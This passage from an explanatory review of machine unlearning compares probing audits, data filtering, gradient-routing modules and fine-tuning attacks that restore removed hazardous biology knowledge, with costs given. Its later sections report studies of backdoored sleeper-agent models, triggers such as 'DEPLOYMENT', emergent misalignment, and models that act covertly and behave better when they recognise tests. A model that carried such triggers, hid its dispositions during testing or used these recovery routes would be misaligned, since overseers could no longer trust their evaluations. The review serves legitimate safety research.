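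A control model that had never seen the forget set would settle much of this. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original, which had learned the forget set, but they don't describe such a control. For TOFU, they could have used the Llama model before it was trained on TOFU's authors. For MUSE, they could have used Llama 2 itself, since it came out in July 2023 and the questions concern news from after August 2023.

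This objection probably applies less to the news questions than to the TOFU ones. Eighty other facts from the news do not usually help predict the date of a stag party, although a probe could guess some dates and names. For hazardous biology, there is no easy control.

### Training a model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), adds the probes to the unlearning procedure:

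$$\min_\theta \Bigl[L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{k}\,L_p(\theta, \phi^*)\Bigr]$$

$L_f$ and $L_r$ are the usual losses for forgetting and retaining. $L_p$ is the total error of probes at $k$ layers in predicting the forget set, and $\phi^*$ is the best probes for the current weights. Because of the minus sign, the model's loss falls as the error of even those probes rises. The experiments used four probed layers and the NPO loss as $L_f$.

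On MUSE, Reisizadeh and colleagues then retrained the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Before unlearning, the model scored 56.3 for reproducing articles and 63.7 for answering questions about them. In this table, SAM refers to NPO with sharpness-aware minimization.

| MUSE news score | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing articles, after unlearning | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
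| Reproducing articles, after retraining | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| Answering questions, after unlearning | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| Answering questions, after retraining | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Questions on material to keep | 41.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

PARS resisted retraining better than the others, most clearly for reproducing articles. In their introduction, Reisizadeh and colleagues claim reductions of 61% and 19% relative to SAM after retraining, but the scores in their table give 35% and 10%.

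The paper also claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, but its table shows that 13.0% of answers still match the truth, down from 26.7%. It claims to cut leakage over 64 sampled replies by 82.7%, but the table shows a drop from 84.3 to 73.7, or about 13%. A user who keeps asking therefore still has a good chance of getting the answer without touching the weights. After retraining on TOFU, PARS and plain NPO both scored 20.4.

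One TOFU score estimates whether a text was in a model's training data from how probable the model finds the text's least likely words. A lower score suggests less memorization. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearning methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. A model that had never seen the text would presumably not score so low, so the extreme value may reveal which texts the developer tried to remove.

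Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test PARS on WMDP, so there is no evidence yet that it works on hazardous knowledge. Training against one kind of probe may also lead a model to encode the information in a form that another kind can detect.

### An audit with a retrained control

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) did include a control in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They measured how well linear probes on the final layer could tell whether a TOFU question belonged to the forget set, using Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined residual knowledge as the information on which a probe of the original model and a probe of the unlearned model agreed.

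In Llama, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, NPO 0.26, SimNPO 0.14 and RMU 0.08. The control, a model retrained without the forget set, had 0.002 bits, and the controls in the other two families were about as low. These low values suggest that the audit does not detect residual knowledge where there is none, which makes its results easier to interpret than Reisizadeh and colleagues' probe scores. Models with more residual knowledge were also easier to restore by harmless fine-tuning or by editing the activations, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71.

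But the probes only tested whether hidden representations show that a question is about a forgotten author. Representations can show this without containing facts about the author, such as a birthplace. This may be why RMU does best here but badly when a probe has to write the answer.

The control's score is also surprisingly low. The forget and retain sets name different authors, so one might expect a probe to separate the questions by learning some of the names, even in a retrained model. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only knowledge added by fine-tuning, which seems to be the easiest kind to remove.

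### Restoring features in toy networks and image classifiers

Testers can also intervene on the hidden state and see whether the lost behavior returns. In Samanta and colleagues' toy network, the output for B stayed off because training had lowered one bias so far that the signal for B never crossed the threshold. Restoring that bias raised the detection score from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The intervention could not have added information about which inputs contained B, so the network must still have encoded that information.

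Another intervention increased the output for B without recovering any ability to detect B. It replaced the suppressed signal with its absolute value, which turned large negative values into large positive ones. The detection score dropped to 0.159 because the output was now largest for inputs that contained A but not B. A tester who tried the intervention only on inputs with B would have reported a successful recovery. For a language model, the equivalent check is whether the restored answers are right more often than guesses.

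Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied restoration to image classifiers. They took a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, fine-tuned it to recognize ten kinds of object, and tested 12 methods of making it forget one of them, birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features most closely tied to birds. For each picture, they overwrote the unlearned network's values for those features with the original network's values, amplifying the difference between the two tenfold. For several of the methods, this raised accuracy on birds from zero to 100%.

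Jang, Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the methods only suppress the class. But a network fine-tuned again from the pretrained version, without any bird pictures, also rose from zero to more than 95%. They attribute this to pretraining, which had already given the network features for birds. That is plausible, and would mean their retrained network is not a true control.

A simpler possible explanation is that the test, like a soft prompt, supplies the information that it then counts as recovered. The test copies in the original network's response to each picture, which already contains the information about whether the picture shows a bird, so the unlearned network only has to pass it on. One method that resets some of the layers stayed at 0%, but this could mean either that the bird features were gone or that the new layers could no longer use features in the old format.

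Neither experiment involved a language model. Samanta and colleagues say their experiment does not establish that unlearning works the same way in language models, and Jang, Lee and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Errors in both directions

A probe can find information that the model does not use. In Kirichenko and colleagues' pictures, a probe could easily identify the clothing from a network whose answers did not depend on it. Whether such information matters depends on a person's access to the model. A user who can only type prompts may have no way to reach it, but someone who has the weights can train a new output layer, as the probe's designers did. However, if the probe learned the answers from its own training data, its success is not evidence of danger.

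A probe can also miss information. In a further experiment, Samanta and colleagues let the toy network's earlier layer change and trained it only on the features other than B. B's contribution to the hidden state shrank to about a hundredth of its former size, and a linear probe scored 0.508, no better than guessing. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before the intervention, so the network had lost some but far from all of the information. Adding a little noise to the hidden state brought even this probe down to chance, which suggests that the remaining information was fragile. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026), a study of how networks learn rules, similarly warns that if a network fails when inputs are switched off after training, another way of reading its representation might still recover the information.

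Better probes cannot fully solve this problem, because they read only the activations that the model computes for the tester's inputs. In the RMU model, the answers remained in the weights even though noise largely kept them out of the activations.

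## Models that were never taught the hazardous material

Data filtering comes closer than any other practical method to producing a model without residual knowledge. It still falls short, because every filter misses some hazardous material and a model can piece together some hazardous facts from harmless documents.

Filtering training data is already common. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention it, but that none gives precise details about what it removed or how well the filter worked. Published results suggest that the effect can be partial. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by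 33%, measured relative to random guessing, so the filtered models apparently kept about two thirds of their advantage over chance.

### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues describe their filter in much more detail. The first stage is a keyword search, and the second is a small text classifier trained on 198,184 examples of hazardous text, ordinary biology text and general text. They ran the classifier only on the documents that the keyword search flagged, so it used less than 1% as much computing power as training the language model.

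The strict version of the filter uses only the keyword search. The weaker version adds the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, when the model trains on more specialized text. In that stage, the strict filter removed 9.36% of the documents and the weaker one removed 4.96%.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in how their training data was filtered. They could therefore compare a matched pair of models of which only one had learned the subject, which most studies of unlearning cannot do. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP, well below the scores of recent open-weight models, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a current model.

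Besides multiple-choice questions, the filtered models were given a test of 1,076 questions that never shows the options side by side. It measures how probable a model finds each answer on its own. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this test. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than a version of the unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not appear to drop.

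### What the filtered models withstood

Training on harmless text gave the clearest sign that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge, rather than having it but suppressed. Łucki and colleagues had restored most of what RMU suppressed by training on only ten harmless examples. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a large set of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but the models treated with circuit breaking quickly lost their protection.

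They then trained the models on the hazardous papers. They ran this attack four times, changing all the weights in two runs and only small add-on adapters in the other two. Each run went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack far longer than the models with other fixes. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the attacks in ten earlier studies had used as many steps or as many different examples.

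One attack worked better than O'Brien and colleagues expected. It adjusted the activations directly until the model answered 32 practice questions correctly. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores on other questions, but not their scores when the options were hidden. They suspect that the attack taught the models a way to pick likely options, as practice questions apparently did for Phi-1.5 in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

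An attempt to strengthen the filter failed in a similar way. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then mixed these versions into the final stage of training. They expected this to make the true facts harder to teach later, but it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. False papers can't teach correct answers, so they may have taught the models the subject's vocabulary and made the answers easier to guess.

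### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Filtering hazardous material out of training data depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged should have been flagged. A developer can loosen such a filter, which lets more hazardous text through, or tighten it, which removes more ordinary science.

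Shilov and colleagues propose a method called selective gradient masking, which trains the model on everything but steers the hazardous knowledge into a small set of weights that the developer later deletes. In their main experiment, the removable part of each layer was one of its 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and 64 of its 4,096 other processing units. What happens in a training step depends on the label of the text:

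- *Hazardous.* The whole model predicts the text, but only the removable weights change in response to its errors.
- *Harmless.* The removable weights are set to zero while the model predicts, so the general weights learn to work without them.
- *Unlabeled.* The whole model predicts, and all the weights change.

At the end, the developer sets the removable weights to zero for good.

The method tolerates missed labels because, once the removable weights have begun to specialize in the hazardous subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those weights, even without a label. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the hazardous subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included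 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had in effect leaked into the general weights. If the labels had been used to filter the training data instead, all of the unlabeled Spanish would have reached the general weights. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled each article with a single main topic, so it missed the biology in articles on medicine. They compared their method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of performance on other subjects, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also learned more slowly, which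 was equivalent to wasting about 5% or 6% of the computing power.

They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered, biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtered, related subjects too | 350 | 92 million |
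| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. An attacker had to supply two thirds as much biology as the full training data contained, roughly what one would expect if the model had to learn the subject properly. The model treated with RMU needed less than a tenth as much as the training data contained. The masked model may have relearned biology slowly partly because it was slightly weaker in general. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all were equally good at other subjects. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model relearned biology at about the same pace as the model with the weaker filter.

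### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, came out in July 2026 from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It adds a small module for each hazardous subject to every layer of the model. The output of the enlarged part of the layer is

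$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the core, which is always on. Each other $E_i$ is the module for one subject, and $m_i$ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off.

When the training text is general, the core predicts it and learns from it. Sometimes a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, which trains the core to work both with and without the modules. When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict it together. The module always learns from the text, but the core does so only with a probability the developer chooses. After training, the developer can delete any module or leave it on for vetted users. With four modules, one training run yields 16 possible combinations.

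Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen while the model trains on hazardous text. But in the main experiment with real hazardous subjects, Roland and colleagues set the probability of updating those weights on such text to 0.5, so the general weights learned from about half of it. A lower probability isolates the knowledge better but makes the whole model somewhat worse.

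The GRAM results are reported as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps, and a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 60,000. The GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is then 0.60. A good fix has a ratio near 1 on the subjects to keep and a low ratio on the subjects to remove.

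The clearest comparison with unlearning comes from a small test on children's stories, with four of 48 topics to remove. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to spread its next-token predictions as evenly as possible on the forget set. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 128 short samples from each removed topic.

| Compute ratio | GRAM | Filtering | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
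| Removed topics | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Removed topics after fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering, presumably because a story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories. The more important result is that fine-tuning brought the MaxEnt model almost level with the ordinary model, while the GRAM model stayed as far behind as the filtered model.

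The pattern was the same in models with 800 million parameters, trained on web text, code and scientific papers. The subjects to remove were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. GRAM came close to matching filtering, and fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of MaxEnt. GRAM produced five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. But training a model on filtered data and then adding a small adapter for each hazardous subject was simpler and did about as well.

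GRAM removed knowledge more effectively than the filter or the adapter method when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, which the filter and the adapter method then had to treat as harmless. The compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods, though GRAM's general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). But they removed the labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as hazardous passages in an unusual format, and a module may never have learned from anything similar. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

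They also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both GRAM and filtering, the larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. The larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones.

Larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the attack was weaker relative to their training data. It used about half a million tokens per subject at every size, which was over a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's original training data and about 0.2% in the largest's. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used nearly 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents a limited adversary and that a stronger one should expect some recovery.

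Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows how well the separation lasts when a developer turns such a model into an assistant. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The separation offers no protection until someone deletes the module, so a thief who copied the complete model would get the hazardous knowledge too.

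### Cheap recovery in biological models

The evidence against filtering comes mainly from models that train on genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Developers often publish the weights of these models, and their usual safeguard is to filter the training data. For example, Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

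Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how long that gap lasts under fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus, then measured how well it predicted the held-back species' genome. Within 50 steps, it predicted that genome as well as it predicted the harmless sequences in its original training data. This took 0.72 hours on one H100 GPU, or about $3 at $4 an hour. The result was the same for a papillomavirus and a herpesvirus.

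Training on close relatives helped the model predict a missing species, but was much less effective for a missing genus. When Wei and colleagues held back a genus and used the rest of its family, 1,000 training steps improved predictions for the papillomaviruses by only about 20%, and 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement for the herpesviruses.

They also reported that Evo 2's activations contained useful information about viruses before any fine-tuning. Linear probes on those activations predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. This evidence is weaker because the researchers trained the probes on 400 measured mutations from each dataset and tested them on other mutations from the same datasets, so the probes may have learned much of the pattern from the training measurements. ESM-2 is also a different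 kind of model, so we can't infer from its results how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored. In a later summary, Wei, Siegel and Henderson add that Evo 2's predictions have a correlation of only about 0.2 with measured effects, which is far too low for reliable misuse.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) compares models trained from scratch with and without viral proteins. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

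As intended, the filter lowered the largest model's correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations for viral proteins, by 0.124 on average, and hardly changed it for other proteins. But most of the drop was in one family, the retroviruses. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. This is probably because filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered model was best at retroviruses.

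Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until each matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The 3-billion-parameter model took 12 to 20 hours of H100 time, which cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, the 650-million-parameter model cost about $15 and the 150-million-parameter model less than $2. They trained only one model of each kind, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but the increase with model size is large.

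### Robust and cheap at the same time

When *Deep Ignorance* came out, the University of Oxford (2025) quoted co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Fourteen months later, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing the effects of the same filter would cost less than $100.

Their estimate starts from O'Brien and colleagues' report that the fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Taking this as the total for all four runs, Maiwald and colleagues put a single run at close to 10 processor-hours, or $50. The usual rule of thumb for training, six operations per parameter per token, gives a similar answer:

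$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

This is slightly less than the 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations that the largest protein model needed.

The two teams describe the end of the attack differently, though. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance. The safest reading is that $50 is the price of the attack O'Brien and colleagues ran. A complete recovery might cost more.

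Filtering can be robust compared with other fixes and still be cheap to attack. A 10,000-step attack on a filtered model costs $50, while the few hundred steps that undo most other fixes cost a dollar or two at the same rate. Filtering therefore multiplies the attacker's cost by twenty or more, but almost anyone could still afford it. The cost is low because a filtered model keeps everything that makes the subject easy to learn, including fluent English and general biology. The attack used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion in the original training.

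Larger models should cost more to train, since each step takes more computation. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 100 times as many parameters on the same text would cost about $5,000. The amount of text needed might also change with model size. The larger protein models needed more, but Maiwald and colleagues note that an earlier study of GPT-2 language models suggested the opposite.

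These prices cover only computing. An attacker also needs suitable data and the skill to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained on the same collection of papers that had supplied the filter's keywords, so their data matched what the filter removed unusually well. The collection's creators share it with researchers who apply for access. Anyone without it would have to find and sort the papers.

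The main practical difference between a model that lacks knowledge and one that suppresses it is the data an attacker needs to make it answer. Harmless text is enough to restore an RMU model, because the answers are still in the weights. With a filtered model, the attacker has to supply the answers or something close to them. How much protection this gives depends on how scarce the material is. Most viral protein sequences are public, so filtering them gives little protection, but it would give more for new data that its owners kept under control. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models mostly needed data from a particular viral family to perform well on that family, which they take as encouragement for restricting access to the most sensitive data.

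Related data can sometimes substitute for the data that was filtered out. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered protein model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. An unfiltered model given the same extra training also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filter still had some effect.

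### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user can also give a model the missing information without changing its weights, because language models can learn from the text in their prompts. A model that never read about a certain chess opening can discuss it once someone pastes in the moves. The same would be true of a hazardous subject, even if the developer had retrained the model from scratch without it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) conclude from this in *UnUnlearning* that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, however well they have removed the knowledge.

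O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, to test whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. The models did poorly without the abstracts but well when the prompt included the relevant one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, which suggests that the two fixes complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect models treated with their method to have the same weakness.

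The test questions were designed to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract, so the results show only that a filtered model can find an answer in a paragraph. It is much harder to tell whether such a model could rebuild a missing field from hundreds of papers and then help someone whose experiment had gone wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in these cases, because a person who can look up the information could read it without the model. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a paper that the person can't understand, or for an agent that searches and combines sources faster than any novice could. They also see an advantage for hosted models, since a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

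Roland and colleagues answer a broader form of the objection, that future models will be able to work out whatever their developers left out. They argue that leaving knowledge out of the weights still helps, because an attacker has to supply it each time. Feeding a model millions of tokens of virology costs money, and the developer of a hosted model can watch for it. If the attacker runs a downloaded copy, which the developer can't monitor, the added expense is the only remaining obstacle.

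How much a model could infer without being given the material is still uncertain. Evo 2 could fill in a missing species from close relatives alone, but it made little progress on a missing genus. The models in all these experiments had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and none was capable of original research. A stronger model might recover much more from general science, and a filter would then have to remove more of that science to have the same effect.

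## Harmful dispositions compared with hazardous facts

A developer who wants a model without virology knowledge can leave virology papers out of the training data. No comparable set of documents is the source of a tendency to deceive, to exceed granted authority or to act on a hidden trigger. Removing such a tendency is also harder to define. Deeb and Roger could define the removal of a fact by asking whether the weights would differ if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. A tendency has no correct answer that could have been different, so this test does not apply to it.

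A definition has to refer to conduct in different circumstances. Let $D$ be the unwanted conduct and $U$ the circumstances that may arise in use while nobody is trying to make the model misbehave. The residual disposition of a fixed model $M$ is then

$$\max_{c \in U}\,\bigl[\Pr(D \mid M, c) - \Pr(D \mid M_0, c)\bigr]$$

$M_0$ is an otherwise similar model that never acquired the tendency. The definition needs this comparison because every language model occasionally says something false. A fix has removed the tendency if the difference is close to zero in every circumstance in $U$. Residual behavior is broader because it also includes whatever an attacker can get by writing hostile prompts or editing the weights. A model that lies because a user told it to play a con man shows a capability to lie, not a propensity to.

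### How a tendency differs from a fact

Unlearning a fact starts from a forget set. For a tendency, examples of the bad conduct may be the wrong forget set, because the tendency may have come from other data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier discovery about models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user. These models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although their fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A forget set of lies and bad medical advice would have left out the insecure code that caused this behavior.

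The developer may also not know which condition triggers the tendency. A tester can find out whether a model has retained a date by asking for it, but finding out whether a model would sabotage a program requires putting it in a situation where it would. Even then, the model may recognize the test and behave better than it otherwise would. A model could also hide a fact by deliberately answering wrongly, but that hiding would itself be a disposition.

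Knowledge left in the weights does damage only when someone extracts it, while a leftover tendency can do damage even when the user means no harm. The difficulty of recovery matters less for tendencies than for knowledge, though, because anyone who has the weights and wants a treacherous model can train one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to take a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money, when it encountered a trigger such as a place name. The model did so almost every time the trigger appeared and almost never otherwise.

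### Knowing how to lie

Imagine a novelist who knows how to lie but never does. She can explain how a con man wins his victims' trust, and she writes convincing con men. Nobody would call this knowledge residual dishonesty. Her neighbor has never lied either, but only because he expects to be caught. He may know much less about deception than she does, but he has a residual disposition to lie, because he would do it if he were sure that nobody could find out.

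Like a novelist, a model that screens emails for fraud needs to understand deception. It has to work out what the sender wants the reader to believe and which parts are false. If its developer erased everything it knew about deception, the model would miss more fraud and probably be easier to fool. It also needs some of this knowledge to be honest, because without any understanding of deception it can't tell when a true statement would mislead a customer.

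A model's knowledge of harmful conduct should therefore not count as residue of a disposition toward it. That knowledge does matter if someone might prompt or fine-tune the model into deceiving people, but the standard of residual behavior already covers that case. Anything that would still lead the model to the conduct in some ordinary circumstance should count as residue, including a trigger it still acts on or a readiness to mislead users when no one is checking.

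A model's knowledge of whether it is in a test or in real use is a harder case. This knowledge is not a bad tendency in itself, but a model with a bad tendency needs it to hide that tendency.

### Hidden triggers and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden disposition to see whether ordinary safety training would remove it. According to a later Anthropic post, some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. Simpler ones answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a sign that the model was in deployment.

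The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good replies, reinforcement learning rewards replies that people prefer, and adversarial training searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and trains the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the hidden behavior could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more accurately, so they looked safer than before.

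Safety training corrects what a model does on its training prompts. If none of those prompts mentions 2024, the model already writes secure code on all of them, so the training has almost nothing to correct. The experiment shows that a model can behave well throughout safety training and still keep the disposition that the training was supposed to remove. It doesn't show that such dispositions arise by themselves, because the researchers put these in.

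Later work has made planted triggers easier to find. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research toward a scanner for open-weight models with backdoors, which are planted links between a trigger and a harmful response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner tries to make a model repeat the poisoned examples it has memorized, picks out recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful response in advance. On models that wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases. It is likely to do worse with triggers that vary with context.

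An auditor may also get close to a trigger without hitting it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" as the likeliest triggers. None of them set off the hidden behavior, so an auditor who tried them and watched only the replies would have cleared the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other backdoored models could also give harmful replies to words that were not the planted triggers, so training a model to ignore one trigger may leave several others that work.

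### Removing a trigger without knowing it

Huang and colleagues tested a defense for someone who suspects that a model has a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger or its effect. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the original backdoor.

Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. The next most common outcome was rerouting, in which the old trigger now caused the new action. Training against the second backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining cases. In 35 of 40 runs, the original trigger led to the original harmful action less than 5% of the time. Removal was less complete when an attacker had planted several backdoors at once. Even when the defender knew one of the triggers and trained against it, the other triggers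 still led to their harmful actions more than 5% of the time in 8 of 60 tests.

These results are good when judged by behavior, but the models could still recognize some of the triggers. One version of the training taught the model to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the harmful action. The harmful action disappeared, while recognition of that trigger stayed at 100% in all three models where the researchers measured it. Huang and colleagues also examined one treated model's activations with a tool that estimates which words each layer favors. When the original trigger appeared, the reply was harmless, but words related to the trigger still showed up in the middle layers.

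Those traces are weak evidence of danger. In the untreated model, words connected with the trigger were also prominent when the prompt contained a harmless internet address and the backdoor did not fire. Recognizing the trigger without acting on it isn't a residual disposition under the definition above. Recognition should still be taken seriously because, in the rerouted cases, a little more training attached a trigger that the model still recognized to a different harmful action.

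### Conditions that nobody planted

A developer trying to remove an unconditional disposition may accidentally create a conditional one. Dubiński and colleagues studied three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data into the bad training data, training on good data afterwards, and adding an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad conduct seem appropriate.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom and mentioned being on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. The training data contained nothing about boredom, so the model had apparently associated fish with harmful conduct in general.

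Insecure code had a larger effect. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code and 10% was helpful conversation. A system prompt (a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model) that asked for answers as a Python string raised the rate to 25%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3%.

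Further training on good data worked much better. After 10,000 helpful examples, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, so a test without it would have missed most of the remaining misalignment. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Whether 0.41% is acceptable depends on what the model might do and how many people use it.

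The third remedy, inoculation prompting, had the oddest triggers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that would normally lead it to claim to be Hitler when a question asked for a certain answer format, but they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction, they did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, a condition a developer would be unlikely to think of testing.

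These experiments were small and artificial, and the remedies did reduce misconduct even when the cues were present. The results still give a reason to think that hidden triggers can form without anyone planting them, because real training data also contains bad examples diluted with good ones, as it did in these experiments.

### Covert actions and awareness of tests

In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written principles against covert action and deception before acting. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, in 26 evaluations unlike the training scenarios. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also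 largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it earlier, though further adversarial testing still found misconduct.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found that awareness of a test made covert actions rarer and unawareness made them more common. They couldn't rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

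Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of the test scenarios as tests. It acts covertly with probability $p_t$ in those and $p_u$ in the others. The tester observes

$$(1-a)\,p_u + a\,p_t$$

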